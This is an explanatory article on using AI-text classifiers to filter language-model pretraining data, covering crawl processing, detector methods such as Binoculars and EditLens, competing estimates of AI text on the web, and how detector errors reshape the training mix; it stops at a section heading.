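# What Filtering Pretraining Data with AI-Text Classifiers Selects For

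## How web pages become training data, and why AI text is filtered out

Developers filter pretraining data with AI-text classifiers to keep the output of existing language models out of the text that trains new ones. A developer collects web pages, uses a classifier, also called a detector, to score how likely each page is to be AI text, and drops or down-weights the pages with high scores. AI text is text that a language model wrote or substantially revised, including an article that a person drafted and a chatbot then reworked. Classifiers miss some AI text and mistake some human writing for AI text. In a collection as large as the web, even a low rate of the second error removes a great many human-written pages.

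Pretraining is the first and largest stage in building a language model. The developer feeds text to a neural network and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The South Korean developers of the A.X K1 model, for example, assembled 10 trillion tokens (*A.X K1 Technical Report*, 2026). Later stages turn the network into a usable assistant, but much of its knowledge and phrasing comes from pretraining, so developers choose the text carefully.

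### From crawl to training mix

Most open pretraining corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Roughly once a month, its crawler requests billions of pages and stores them as a snapshot, or crawl. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 2.74 billion captures per crawl between January 2019 and August 2026. About 1.59 billion of these held at least 500 characters of main text.

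Suppose a heating engineer publishes a page on how to bleed a radiator, with six paragraphs of advice between a menu and a company disclaimer. The crawler saves the page's HTML, the code from which a browser draws it. A text extractor then strips out the code and tries to discard the boilerplate, which is text that a site's template repeats across pages, such as menus, disclaimers and footers. If this works, only the six paragraphs remain. Developers also have to choose how much formatting to keep. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's team tested several cleaning set-ups, found that markdown markers (the symbols that encode headings and bold type) hurt performance, and removed them all.

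A language identifier then labels the page as English; Meta's identifier sorted documents into 176 languages. Next come rule-based filters, which are crude but take almost no compute. The rules behind Dolma, an open training corpus, drop lines that do not end in punctuation and reject pages with heavy repetition, too few common English words or too many bullet points. Other rule sets, which *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reviews, discard any page with fewer than three sentences or with a word from a blocklist. The radiator page should pass all of these. If the engineer copied the advice from a manufacturer's manual, however, the page may still be dropped during deduplication, which removes text that also occurs elsewhere.

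A quality classifier scores the surviving pages for their usefulness in training, regardless of who or what wrote them. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025), which describes an Indian model, sorted documents into low, medium and high quality and kept only the high-quality ones. The measure of quality can be narrow. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) applied an English scorer of educational value to Korean pages and found that it frequently threw out useful documents, such as game guides, consumer reviews and travel guides, because they have little to do with a school curriculum.

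In the last step, mixing, the developer decides how much weight to give web text relative to code, books and other sources. The result is the training mix, which is the final set of documents and the weight given to each kind of text.

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), a study of websites that consist mostly of AI text, put 50.3 million pages from Common Crawl through filters broadly similar to those used for training data. The minimum length removed the most pages, since 92.1% contained English text but only 32.0% had at least 200 tokens of it. Dolma's rules reduced the share to 27.1%, and a limit on duplicated text reduced it to 20.7%. The aim was to find prose that a detector could score reliably, so the figures are only a rough guide to what a training pipeline discards.

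### Where an AI-text classifier would fit

A developer could insert an AI-text classifier anywhere after text extraction. Running it late, alongside the quality classifier, costs less because cheaper filters have already reduced the number of pages. He and Govindan paid about $100 to run 1,320 pages through Pangram's commercial detector. At that rate, the 1.59 billion text pages of an average crawl would cost about $120 million. They spent about $300 on rented computing to run Binoculars, a free detector, on 15 pages from each of 100,000 sites, which scales to a little over $300,000 per crawl. Both crawl figures are extrapolated from small jobs, and a large customer would surely negotiate, but the gap is wide enough to affect which detector a developer can afford to run on every page.

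The simplest filter drops every page whose score exceeds a cut-off. A gentler one gives suspicious pages less weight, so a page with a middling score can still enter the training data. A developer can also filter whole sites by scoring a sample of pages from each domain and excluding the domain if most of them look like AI text. Developers already exclude domains for other reasons. *EngGPT2* (2026) removed every address on a list of publishers, news outlets and similar sites to keep out copyrighted material.

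Using only old crawls requires no classifier. DCLM-Pool, a widely used collection of Common Crawl pages, stops before 2023. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) says that it probably contains only a small amount of AI text, and predicts that the share in Common Crawl will grow. A cut-off by date avoids misclassifying individual pages as AI text, but it discards everything people have written since, including all news of later events.

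*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found that learned quality classifiers fail to separate AI-generated text from human-written text, so the ordinary steps of the pipeline can't replace a dedicated AI-text classifier.

### Thresholds and errors

A classifier gives each page a score, and someone has to choose the threshold, which is the lowest score at which a page is flagged as AI text. Prevalence is the true share of AI text among the pages. Sensitivity is the share of AI-text pages that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written pages that it wrongly flags.

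If 500 of 10,000 pages are AI text (a prevalence of 5%), a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% flags 400 of them. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 95 of the 9,500 human pages, so 19% of the 495 pages it removes are human work. If only 100 of the 10,000 pages were AI text, the same classifier would flag 80 of them and 99 human pages, so most of what it removed would be human. He and Govindan make the same point with a detector that catches all AI text, whose flags are still wrong about one time in six at 5% prevalence and a 1% false positive rate.

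Raising the threshold removes fewer human-written pages but lets more AI text through. A common procedure is to set the threshold to give a fixed false positive rate on text that predates capable language models, and accept the resulting sensitivity. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) set two detectors so that each flagged 1% of Wikipedia articles from before the release of GPT-3.5. At those thresholds, the detectors flagged over 5% of newly created English articles.

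A false positive rate set on one kind of text may not hold on another. Visokay and colleagues chose a threshold for Pangram's free detector, Open Pangram, that gave 1% false positives on human text from a benchmark. They then ran the detector on control crawls, web snapshots from before 2022, where almost every flag must be a false positive. It flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages.

### Reasons for filtering

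The best-known reason for filtering out AI text is model collapse, the loss of accuracy and variety in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) call this an empirical concern now that so much new text comes from models. A second worry is blandness, and the same study found some support for it. The pages its detector flagged were, on average, 33% more similar to one another in meaning than the other pages. People also fear that AI text will fill the training data with errors. Dolezal and colleagues had 50 annotators check factual claims from the sampled pages and found no significant link between the amount of AI text in a month's sample and its error rate. Visokay and colleagues argue that earlier models increasingly pass on their conventions, style and norms to newer ones through the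 web.

The evidence on blandness and errors describes the web, so it is only indirect evidence of what a model would learn from it. It is also fairly thin, because Dolezal and colleagues correlated monthly averages over less than three years, while many other things about the web changed along with the share of AI text.

### How much AI text the crawls hold

Published estimates of how much web text is AI-generated differ widely, and much of the variation comes from counting different things. The most important difference is whether an estimate covers only new pages or all pages in a crawl, since most of the older pages predate chatbots.

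Dolezal and colleagues drew monthly samples of newly archived pages from the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of the web, and found that about 35% were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. They scored the longest paragraph of each English page, provided it had at least 100 words. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, from a search-engine optimisation firm, puts the share at half of new articles. Its sample was narrower, consisting of 55,400 English-language addresses from Common Crawl, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). It included only dated articles and listicles of at least 100 words, the sort of page people produce in bulk to attract search traffic. Graphite finds that the share among new articles has hardly moved since early 2025, but the share in the crawls as a whole can still rise as new pages accumulate and old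 ones disappear.

He and Govindan estimate that 20.9% of sites from early 2026 consist mostly of AI text. This figure appears to be based on the 2,839 sites whose first capture in their sample dates from that period. Across all 117,069 sites, sampled from 2020 onwards, the share is 7.3%. Their definition excludes sites where people wrote the text and a model only polished it. Both numbers are lower bounds because their detector, Binoculars, misses text from many of the newest models. This may also explain why the share among new sites fell after reaching 25.0% in the first half of 2025.

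For someone building a corpus from a recent crawl, the share of all its pages that contain AI text matters most. Two studies disagree on that share, though both used Open Pangram on nearly the same material. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) flagged 10% of English pages in the July 2026 crawl. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 23.6% of all eligible pages in the August 2026 crawl, and 32.8% of the English-only ones, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text.

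| Study | What it counts | Text and detector | Correction for detector error | Share of AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 crawl | Whole body text; Open Pangram | None | 10% (35% of dated pages published since ChatGPT) |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with 500 or more characters of main text, all languages, August 2026 crawl | Main text; Open Pangram, with Binoculars on pages containing English | False positives and misses | 24% (33% of English-only pages) |
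| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, mid-2025 | Longest paragraph; Pangram v3 | None | 35% |
| He and Govindan | Sites with at least 15 usable English pages, early 2026 | Main text; Binoculars | None (lower bound) | 20.9% |
| Graphite | New English articles and listicles | Three commercial detectors | False positives only | About 50% |

Chance does not explain a gap between 10% and 33%, because the margin of sampling error for the Pew sample of 10,000 pages is about 0.6 percentage points.

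The choice of pages explains part of the difference between the two estimates. Visokay and colleagues leave out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which leaves only 58% of Common Crawl captures. If the same proportion held for English and every excluded page were free of AI text, their 33% would fall to about 19% of all English captures. The teams also ran the detector on different text. Pew used Common Crawl's own plain-text files, which contain all of a page's body text, while Visokay and colleagues used an extractor that tries to keep only the main text. A long menu around a short AI-written article might well lower the page's score, though neither study tested this.

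Their thresholds differ as well. The Pew Research Center flags pages that score at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, a threshold its researchers chose to align the results with Pangram's commercial model. At that threshold, Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with the 4.5% that Visokay and colleagues found on English-only control pages. Pew's combination of text and threshold is evidently stricter.

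Then there is the correction for error. If *f* is the share of pages flagged, *a* the false positive rate and *s* the sensitivity, the flagged share is a blend of correct and mistaken flags:

*f* = (prevalence × *s*) + (1 − prevalence) × *a*

Solving for prevalence gives (*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*), a correction Pew did not make. With Pew's flag rate of 10%, a false-positive rate of 1%, and the sensitivities of 66% to 100% that Visokay and colleagues measured for Open Pangram on English benchmarks, the formula gives a prevalence between 9% and 14%. This range is only a rough guide because those sensitivities were measured at a different threshold. But for a 10% flag rate to be consistent with a true share of 33%, the detector would have to catch only about 28% of AI pages, so correction alone is unlikely to close the gap.

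Visokay and colleagues make their own attempt to reconcile the estimates. They calculate that the same detector, run on all English captures without text extraction, would flag roughly 13% to 19%. That whole range is above Pew's 10%, though they write that it "brackets" Pew's figure, so some of the disagreement remains unexplained.

The higher estimate is also more sensitive to its assumptions than its narrow margin (22.9% to 24.4%) suggests. After 2022, a rise in flags could come from more AI text or more false positives, and the crawls alone aren't enough to tell which. To separate the two, the main model assumes that the detectors' error rates shifted once, after the control crawls, and then held steady. Fifteen versions of the model that share this assumption and let prevalence change over time gave estimates for August 2026 between 22.3% and 24.2%. When the team instead let the false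 positive rate drift from crawl to crawl, in a pilot on a smaller sample, the end-of-series estimate ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed.

Pew's figure of 35% for recent pages appears to agree with Dolezal and colleagues, and Pew makes the comparison itself, but the match may be partly luck. Only 10% to 15% of pages in Pew's samples carry a publication date, and those pages are not a random subset. News stories and blog posts usually have dates, while a shop's product pages often don't.

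AI text probably made up at least about a tenth of the English pages in mid-2026 crawls, perhaps as much as a third of those with a reasonable amount of prose, and a larger share of recent pages than of old ones. The share in an actual training mix could differ. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30% of pages with 300 words or more contain AI text, about twice the share among pages with fewer than 150. A pipeline that discards short pages would therefore tend to raise the share of AI text among the pages it keeps, unless a later step removed it.

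### Who filters

There is little public evidence that developers run AI-text classifiers over their pretraining data. Their technical reports describe many other filters. Meta's account of Llama 3 lists heuristics, model-based quality filters and the removal of domains with adult content or large amounts of personal information. The A.X K1 developers list quality filtering, domain classification and difficulty scoring. The HyperCLOVA X team masked personal data, and the EngGPT2 team added a stage for copyright. None of these steps depends on whether a person or a model wrote the page.

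If technical reports don't mention filtering out AI text, that is only weak evidence that nobody does it. These reports summarize months of data work in a few pages, and developers have commercial reasons to keep the details secret. Dataset cards, the short descriptions that accompany published corpora, may also record steps that a report leaves out. Pangram sells detection by the word and gives away a smaller model, and GPTZero and Copyleaks also offer detectors, but the availability of these tools doesn't show that any developer has used one on a training corpus. It is not known how common this filtering is.

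The reports do document developers adding AI text on purpose. This text is called synthetic data, to distinguish it from AI text that developers collect unintentionally with web pages. The A.X K1 team used a small language model to rephrase Korean web pages, and the HyperCLOVA X team generated new documents from selected high-quality ones, partly because good Korean text is scarce. A developer who wanted both synthetic data and an AI-text filter would have to filter the web pages before adding the synthetic documents, or exempt those documents from the filter.

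## What AI-text classifiers measure

A crawled page doesn't include the drafts or prompts behind its text, so a classifier can use only the finished text. Its score therefore measures features that correlate with a model's involvement. Visokay and colleagues treat such scores as proxies for authorship and note that the same features also appear in human writing.

Most detectors belong to one of two families. Perplexity methods use an existing language model to measure how predictable the words are. Supervised classifiers learn from labelled examples which patterns separate AI text from human writing.

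### Perplexity and the Binoculars score

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity is a measure of how surprising a text is to the model, which here means how low the probabilities of its actual tokens were. To calculate it, take the natural logarithm of each token's probability, average over the *L* tokens of the text and reverse the sign:

log-perplexity = −(1/*L*) × Σ log *p*(token | the tokens before it)

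Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that a language model assigns to the tokens in a text. If every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2. Language models mostly pick likely tokens, so their output tends to have lower perplexity than human writing.

But perplexity also depends on the subject. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer had higher perplexity than the average human or machine text, because a detector doesn't have the prompt that would explain the odd subject. Conversely, "4, 5, 6" after "1, 2, 3" has very low perplexity whoever writes it.

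Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by dividing the log-perplexity by a baseline for the same passage. The baseline, called cross-perplexity, estimates how surprising a language model's own choices would have been at each point. Calculating it takes two similar models that split text into the same tokens. By default, model A is Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version tuned to follow instructions, and model B is the plain Falcon-7B. At each position, the method averages A's log-probabilities over the whole vocabulary, weighting each token *v* by the probability that B gives it:

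log-cross-perplexity = −(1/*L*) × Σ Σ *p*<sub>B</sub>(*v*) × log *p*<sub>A</sub>(*v*)

Binoculars score = log-perplexity under A / log-cross-perplexity

A low score means the words in the text were more predictable than the words a model would typically have chosen in their place. Hans and colleagues flag text that scores below 0.901, and the capybara passage scored 0.73.

A toy example with two-word passages shows what the division does. Suppose a model writes about an odd subject, where several words are plausible at each step, and a person writes about a routine one, where one word is much more likely than the rest. Within each passage, the probabilities are the same at both positions to keep the arithmetic short.

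| | Odd subject, written by a model | Routine subject, written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's probabilities for the possible words | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 |
| Model B's probabilities for the same words | 0.50, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 |
| A's probabilities for the two words written | 0.40 and 0.30 | 0.80 and 0.15 |
| Log-perplexity | 1.060 | 1.060 |
| Log-cross-perplexity | 1.251 | 0.835 |
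| Binoculars score | 0.85 | 1.27 |

The two passages have the same perplexity, but the ratio separates them because a word with a probability of 0.15 is an unusual choice when another word has a probability of 0.80. Real passages need many more tokens for these averages to be reliable.

Binoculars needs no labelled training data. In the original tests, on news, creative writing and student essays, it detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%. But its accuracy depends on the pair of models it uses, and newer models don't necessarily make a better pair. Visokay and colleagues tried replacing Falcon with Qwen2.5-7B but dropped Qwen after poor results on English benchmarks. *SPADE* (2026) uses Binoculars as a baseline, with Falcon and two more recent pairs. It also tests Fast-DetectGPT, a related method that looks for text near a local peak in a model's probabilities.

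Hans and colleagues caution that their score indicates whether a similar language model could have generated a text, not whether one did. A person who writes very predictably can therefore also get a low score.

### Supervised classifiers

Researchers building a supervised classifier start with pairs of human and AI texts on the same subjects, so that the classifier can't tell them apart by subject. For *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text*, Gromadzki, Wróblewska and Kaliska (2026) used human blogs, essays, articles and comments to prompt 21 language models, which rewrote the texts or wrote new ones from their details. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) removed other giveaways by deleting bullet points, section titles and openings such as "Certainly!" from their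 AI texts.

The classifier is usually a pretrained network with a small new final layer. The network may be an encoder, which processes a whole passage at once, or a generative language model. It converts the passage into a list of numbers, which the final layer combines into a single value *z*. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>), then converts *z* into a score *p* between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty of −log *p* on each AI text and −log(1 − *p*) on each human one. Many developers fine-tune the whole network, but Gromadzki and colleagues trained only the final layer.

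The best detector in one study classified up to 99.6% of tokens correctly, but the test texts came from the same corpora as the training texts. According to the study, supervised classifiers often rely on quirks of particular datasets or models and do worse on text from other sources.

Open Pangram, Pangram's free detector, is designed to estimate how much a language model has changed a text, which is a less common target. It belongs to a family of classifiers that Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) developed for this purpose in *EditLens*. The team, which included staff of Pangram Labs, collected reviews, stories, news articles and educational web pages written before capable language models arrived. They then used commercial models to generate entirely new counterparts to these texts and to edit the originals. The 303 editing instructions ranged from correcting the grammar to rewriting everything.

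The team labeled each edited text by comparing it with its original. They converted both versions into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured the cosine distance between them. A distance of 0.03 or less gets a label of 0, because the team considered text with so small an edit still human. A distance of 0.15 or more gets a label of 1. Labels increase linearly between those distances, so a distance of 0.06 gets a label of 0.25. The team also tried a second measure, based on how many phrases in the edited text have a close match in the original. The classifier is trained to predict the label from the edited text alone.

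To score a text, the best EditLens models divide the scale into a few equal buckets, estimate the probability that the text belongs in each, and average the bucket midpoints, weighted by those probabilities. For example, with four buckets and probabilities of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 0.1 × 0.125 + 0.6 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 0.625 + 0.1 × 0.875 = 0.45.

The scores seem to track AI involvement specifically. One pass of AI editing raised the average score of human texts by 0.38 but lowered that of AI-generated texts by only 0.05. When people edited AI-generated texts, the score fell in 89% of cases. These figures are for the strongest EditLens models, which have 24 billion parameters. Open Pangram uses the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B, so its accuracy needs separate tests.

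Raschka (2026), in *Building an AI Text Detector From Scratch*, explains that an ordinary supervised detector's score is the probability that a model wrote a text only with respect to the detector's training data. Suppose that AI text made up half of the training texts and 70% of those that scored 0.7. In a crawl where a tenth of pages are AI text, the same score would mean a chance of about 21%, even if the pages resembled the training texts in every other way. An EditLens score represents a degree of editing, not a probability. In practice, people calibrate such a detector for filtering by choosing a threshold on a separate set of labelled texts, as Visokay and colleagues did.

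### Where human writing ends and AI text begins

A yes-or-no label classes every page as either AI text or human text, even when a person and a chatbot both contributed to it. A heating engineer who has written a page about radiators might ask a chatbot to fix the spelling, which leaves nearly every word in place. If the engineer asks it to translate the page into German, the chatbot chooses every word, but the advice is still the engineer's. The engineer might also type three bullet points and let the chatbot write the rest.

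Text written by both a person and a model is common. Thai and colleagues cite an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which users asked for changes to their own text in about two-thirds of writing requests. Sometimes a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, so each word has a clear author, but when a model paraphrases a whole page that a person wrote, no word belongs wholly to either.

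Researchers have divided this continuum in several ways. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) uses four classes: human text, light AI rewriting, heavy AI rewriting, and text that a model continued from a short opening. *MixDetect* (2026) multiplies the scope of the editing by its intensity, because a light polish of a whole page and a thorough rewrite of one paragraph can amount to the same degree of editing overall. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) separates the source of the ideas from the source of the prose. Of its 36,427 documents, 8,539 have human ideas in AI prose, but only 50 have AI ideas in human prose.

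The threshold determines both which pages count as AI text and how many errors the detector makes. Thai and colleagues set one EditLens model's threshold at 0.039 to separate human texts from all others, and at 0.960 to separate fully generated texts from all others. The model was over 90% accurate at both tasks. A developer would choose a high threshold to keep human drafts that a chatbot had polished, or a low one to keep as little machine phrasing as possible.

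*'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues, 2026) presents AITDNA, a dataset that lets researchers set their own definition of AI text. Ninety-nine people wrote essays and scientific texts in an editor that logged every keystroke-level change and every request to a language model. Participants could ask the model to continue the text or revise a passage, and could accept or reject the result. The logs show which tokens came from the model, so researchers can choose, and vary, the model's share at which a document counts as AI text.

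A detector's apparent accuracy depends heavily on the cut-off, the share of AI-written tokens needed to label a document AI-generated. In tests of a simple predictability detector on six datasets, moving the cut-off between 10% and 50% changed the F1 score by 0.07 on AITDNA and by up to 0.8 on another dataset, even though the texts and the detector stayed the same. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct and runs from 0 to 1. With the cut-off at 50%, Pangram's commercial detector had a false positive rate of 15.5% on AITDNA, but some of those false positives could be documents in which a model wrote a substantial minority of the words.

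When Visokay and colleagues ran both of their detectors on AITDNA, Open Pangram flagged 94.2% of the co-written texts and Binoculars flagged 34.1%. On RAID, a large benchmark of fully generated text, the two detectors had almost identical sensitivities in English, at 72.0% and 72.7%. The large gap therefore appears only on co-written text. A plausible reason is that human words mixed into a text raise its average perplexity, while Open Pangram was trained on many edited texts.

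Neither detector's results closely track the share of the words that a model wrote. Binoculars flagged fewer than half of the documents in which a model wrote more than three-quarters of the tokens. Open Pangram flagged at least a quarter of those in which a model wrote less than a quarter of the tokens. If the detectors flagged web pages at the same rates as these essays, a filter using Open Pangram would remove nearly all co-written pages, and one using Binoculars would keep about two-thirds of them. AITDNA has only 258 co-written texts, all from recruited writers, so the percentages may well differ on the web.

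### Linguistic features and transfer between domains

Some features that distinguish generated text from human text are simple enough to count. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) compared human texts from five domains with the output of eight language models on 14 measures of style. On average, the generated texts' vocabulary was two standard deviations more varied, and their word use was one standard deviation more evenly spread. A linear classifier using only these measures was over 90% accurate in most conditions, but only 79% accurate on texts from GPT-OSS-120B.

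A text can have both a varied vocabulary and low perplexity. Perplexity depends on how predictable each word is from the words before it, and many different words can each be likely in their context.

Compared with their originals, AI-edited texts had only slightly more varied vocabulary and a less even spread of words. The clearest change was in lexical density, the proportion of words that carry content, which had contributed little to identifying generated text. Editing therefore seems to differ from generation in more than degree, and a detector trained only on generated text may miss edited pages.

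Features that work for one kind of text can also fail on another. Xia and colleagues trained separate detectors on scientific abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions, using texts from seven language models and six styles of prompt. Each detector was nearly perfect on new texts of the kind it had trained on. But detectors trained on abstracts were as little as 57% accurate on news, where guessing would give 50%. Those trained on reviews or answers were more accurate on news.

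To find out why, the team checked whether accuracy fell as 80 linguistic features shifted. Between language models, accuracy correlated with the use of the past tense for one type of detector and with the frequency of "it" for another. Between domains, no single feature remained significant after the team corrected for the number of features tested, though the passive voice, which is common in abstracts, had seemed to matter before the correction. The loss probably comes from a broader distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it is later used on.

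Training on more varied text seems to help. The best EditLens model, which was trained on several domains, lost only about four points of F1 (from 0.90 to 0.87) when Thai and colleagues tested it on emails, which were not in its training data. The web is more varied than any of these test sets and includes shop listings, forum threads and council notices. A developer can't predict from a list of linguistic features which human pages a given detector will remove, and needs to test the detector on pages from the crawl itself.

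### Accuracy and computing cost

Benchmarks usually summarize accuracy as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Visokay and colleagues report 0.939 for Open Pangram on RAID, against 0.871 for the next best open detector they tried. Binoculars with the Qwen pair scored 0.702 in English.

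AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, most of which would remove far too much human writing for a filter. Hans and colleagues found that it is often a poor guide to how much AI text a detector catches at false positive rates below 1%. For example, Open Pangram leads on AUROC but is no more sensitive than Binoculars to fully generated text at the thresholds Visokay and colleagues used. Pangram's commercial detector is more sensitive, at about 87% on RAID, as calculated from the overlap Visokay and colleagues report between its misses and Open Pangram's.

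Benchmarks can also overstate the accuracy of a detector that was trained on similar text. Open Pangram was trained on part of the EditLens dataset and scores almost perfectly on the rest. When Visokay and colleagues excluded those results, its combined sensitivity to fully generated English text fell from 89.9% to 72.5%. RAID consists largely of text from models of around 2023, so it is a poor guide to how well detectors work on text from newer models.

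Speed matters as much as accuracy when the job is a whole crawl. On the team's archive, Open Pangram processed 30.1 texts per second and Binoculars 10.6. For the 1.59 billion text pages of an average crawl, one copy of the Open Pangram set-up would need

1,590,000,000 / 30.1 ≈ 52.8 million seconds, or about 611 days.

Binoculars would take about 1,736 days, or nearly five years, to score every page. A hundred copies of Open Pangram could finish in about six days, but they would use as much computing in total as a single copy doing the whole job. Binoculars would cost a little over $300,000 per crawl, extrapolating from He and Govindan's spending. Open Pangram is faster, so it would cost roughly $110,000 if the two detectors ran on similar hardware.

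A smaller classifier would use even less compute but be somewhat less accurate. Visokay and colleagues tested one from the EditLens project with 355 million parameters, about a ninth of Open Pangram's size, and dropped it because Open Pangram matched or beat it on every benchmark that neither had trained on. They could use the larger model because they needed to score only a sample of 5.1 million pages, which takes about two days at 30.1 texts per second. A developer who filters page by page has to score every page that remains after the filters that use less compute, often from dozens of crawls.

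## How error rates turn into a changed training mix

Even a classifier that made no mistakes would change the proportions of the training mix, because AI text is unevenly spread across the web. After correcting for detector error, Visokay and colleagues estimated its prevalence in the August 2026 crawl at 29.5% of .com pages but only 6.1% of .edu pages, which belong mostly to American universities.

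The team also ranked domains by PageRank, which scores a domain higher when more sites link to it and when those sites are themselves widely linked. The most central tier has about 900 domains, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. The least central tier holds 90% of all domains, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. Its prevalence is more than twice that of the most central tier.

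A perfect filter would keep a share 1 − *p* of each group, where *p* is the prevalence of AI text in that group. It would keep 76.4% of all eligible pages, so any group with less AI text than average would make up a larger share of the mix after filtering.

| Group of pages | Prevalence of AI text | Kept by a perfect filter | Change in the group's share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 70.5% | −8% |
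| .net | 20.4% | 79.6% | +4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 85.4% | +12% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 93.9% | +23% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 94.2% | +23% |
| Most central domains | 11.6% | 88.4% | +16% |
| Least central domains | 27.5% | 72.5% | −5% |
| English-only | 32.8% | 67.2% | −12% |
| Bilingual (English and another language) | 20.2% | 79.8% | +4% |
| Non-English | 17.0% | 83.0% | +9% |

The weight of .edu relative to .com rises by a factor of 0.939 / 0.705 = 1.33, although the developer has added no .edu pages. Many developers would welcome this change, but one who had already tuned the balance of sources would have to tune it again.

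The size of the shift depends on whose prevalence figures one uses. The model that Visokay and colleagues fitted estimates some AI text even in the 2019 crawls (0.8% to 4.9%, depending on the tier), so its estimates may be slightly too high. If AI text made up only the growth since December 2021, which was 27.1 percentage points on .com and 4.9 on .edu, removing it would raise the weight of .edu relative to .com by about 30%. Bestvater and colleagues flagged 9.4% of .com pages and 1.0% of .edu pages in the 2026 crawls, and removing exactly those pages would raise that relative weight by only 9%.

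All these figures count pages, whereas developers usually measure a mix in tokens. Long pages contain AI text more often than short ones, so a filter would remove a larger share of the tokens than of the pages.

### Adding the errors

A real classifier also has a sensitivity *s* and a false positive rate *f*. Every page then belongs to one of four groups: AI text that the filter removes, *ps*; AI text that it misses, *p*(1 − *s*); human pages that it removes by mistake, (1 − *p*)*f*; and human pages that it keeps, (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). Two ratios describe the outcome:

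human share of removed pages = (1 − *p*)*f* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

AI share of kept pages = *p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

The first ratio is very sensitive to prevalence. Half of the removed pages are human-written when *ps* = (1 − *p*)*f*, or *p* = *f* / (*s* + *f*). With a sensitivity of 72% and a false positive rate of 1%, this happens at a prevalence of 1.4%. With a false positive rate of 4.5%, it happens at 5.9%, close to the estimated prevalence on university and government sites.

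The share of a group that survives is 1 − *ps* − (1 − *p*)*f*. Dividing one group's surviving share by another's gives the change in their relative weight, as with the perfect filter. Because *p*, *s* and *f* can all differ between groups, a developer needs error rates for each kind of page to predict the new mix, and benchmarks rarely include them.

### False positives on control crawls

Visokay and colleagues measured false positives on web text by running their detectors on 30 control crawls from January 2019 to December 2021. These crawls contain much the same shops, forums and site templates as later ones, but they predate capable chatbots, so the team could treat nearly every flag as a mistake. Earlier models such as GPT-3 had written a little of the web by then, and any of that text the detectors flagged counts as a false positive, so the measured rate is too high, if anything.

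Pangram reports a false positive rate of 0.000 for Open Pangram on 2,038 human texts from its test set. But on the control crawls, thresholds that had given a 1% false positive rate on benchmark text gave 4.5% on 1.34 million English-only pages and 28.5% on bilingual ones. The model's training may explain the bilingual rate, since its model card, Pangram's *editlens_Llama-3.2-3B*, lists English as its only language. The false positives also cluster within domains, which suggests that site templates trigger many of them.

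The team then checked whether the flagged pages might contain AI text. They drew 670 pages at random from each control crawl, 20,100 in all, and ran them through Pangram 4, the company's commercial detector. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 of these pages. Pangram 4 flagged two, neither of which Open Pangram had flagged. On a benchmark of generated text, Pangram 4 had caught 96% of the texts that Open Pangram caught, so it should have confirmed most of the 1,593 flags if they were correct.

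The check is weaker for the oldest kinds of AI text. Dolezal and colleagues found that Pangram v3 failed to detect the output of davinci-002 and babbage-002, two older models that only continue a text, and Pangram 4 may miss it too. But Open Pangram was trained on the output of 2025 chatbots, so GPT-3 text could explain flags on 8% of pages only if there were an implausible amount of it and all of it resembled the chatbots' writing.

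Researchers can also pick control pages by publication date, but the results are harder to interpret. Graphite tested three commercial detectors on 15,700 articles dated between January 2020 and November 2022 and found false positive rates of 1.4% for GPTZero and 1.8% for both Copyleaks and Pangram. An earlier Graphite test of a detector called Surfer gave 4.2%, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Pangram's 1.8% is far above the rate for pages from old crawls, which was two in 20,100. One possible reason is that someone can rewrite an article without changing its date, whereas an old crawl preserves the old wording. A few of the "human" articles may therefore have contained AI text by the time the crawler saved them.

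### Why the same detector gave 1% and 4.5%

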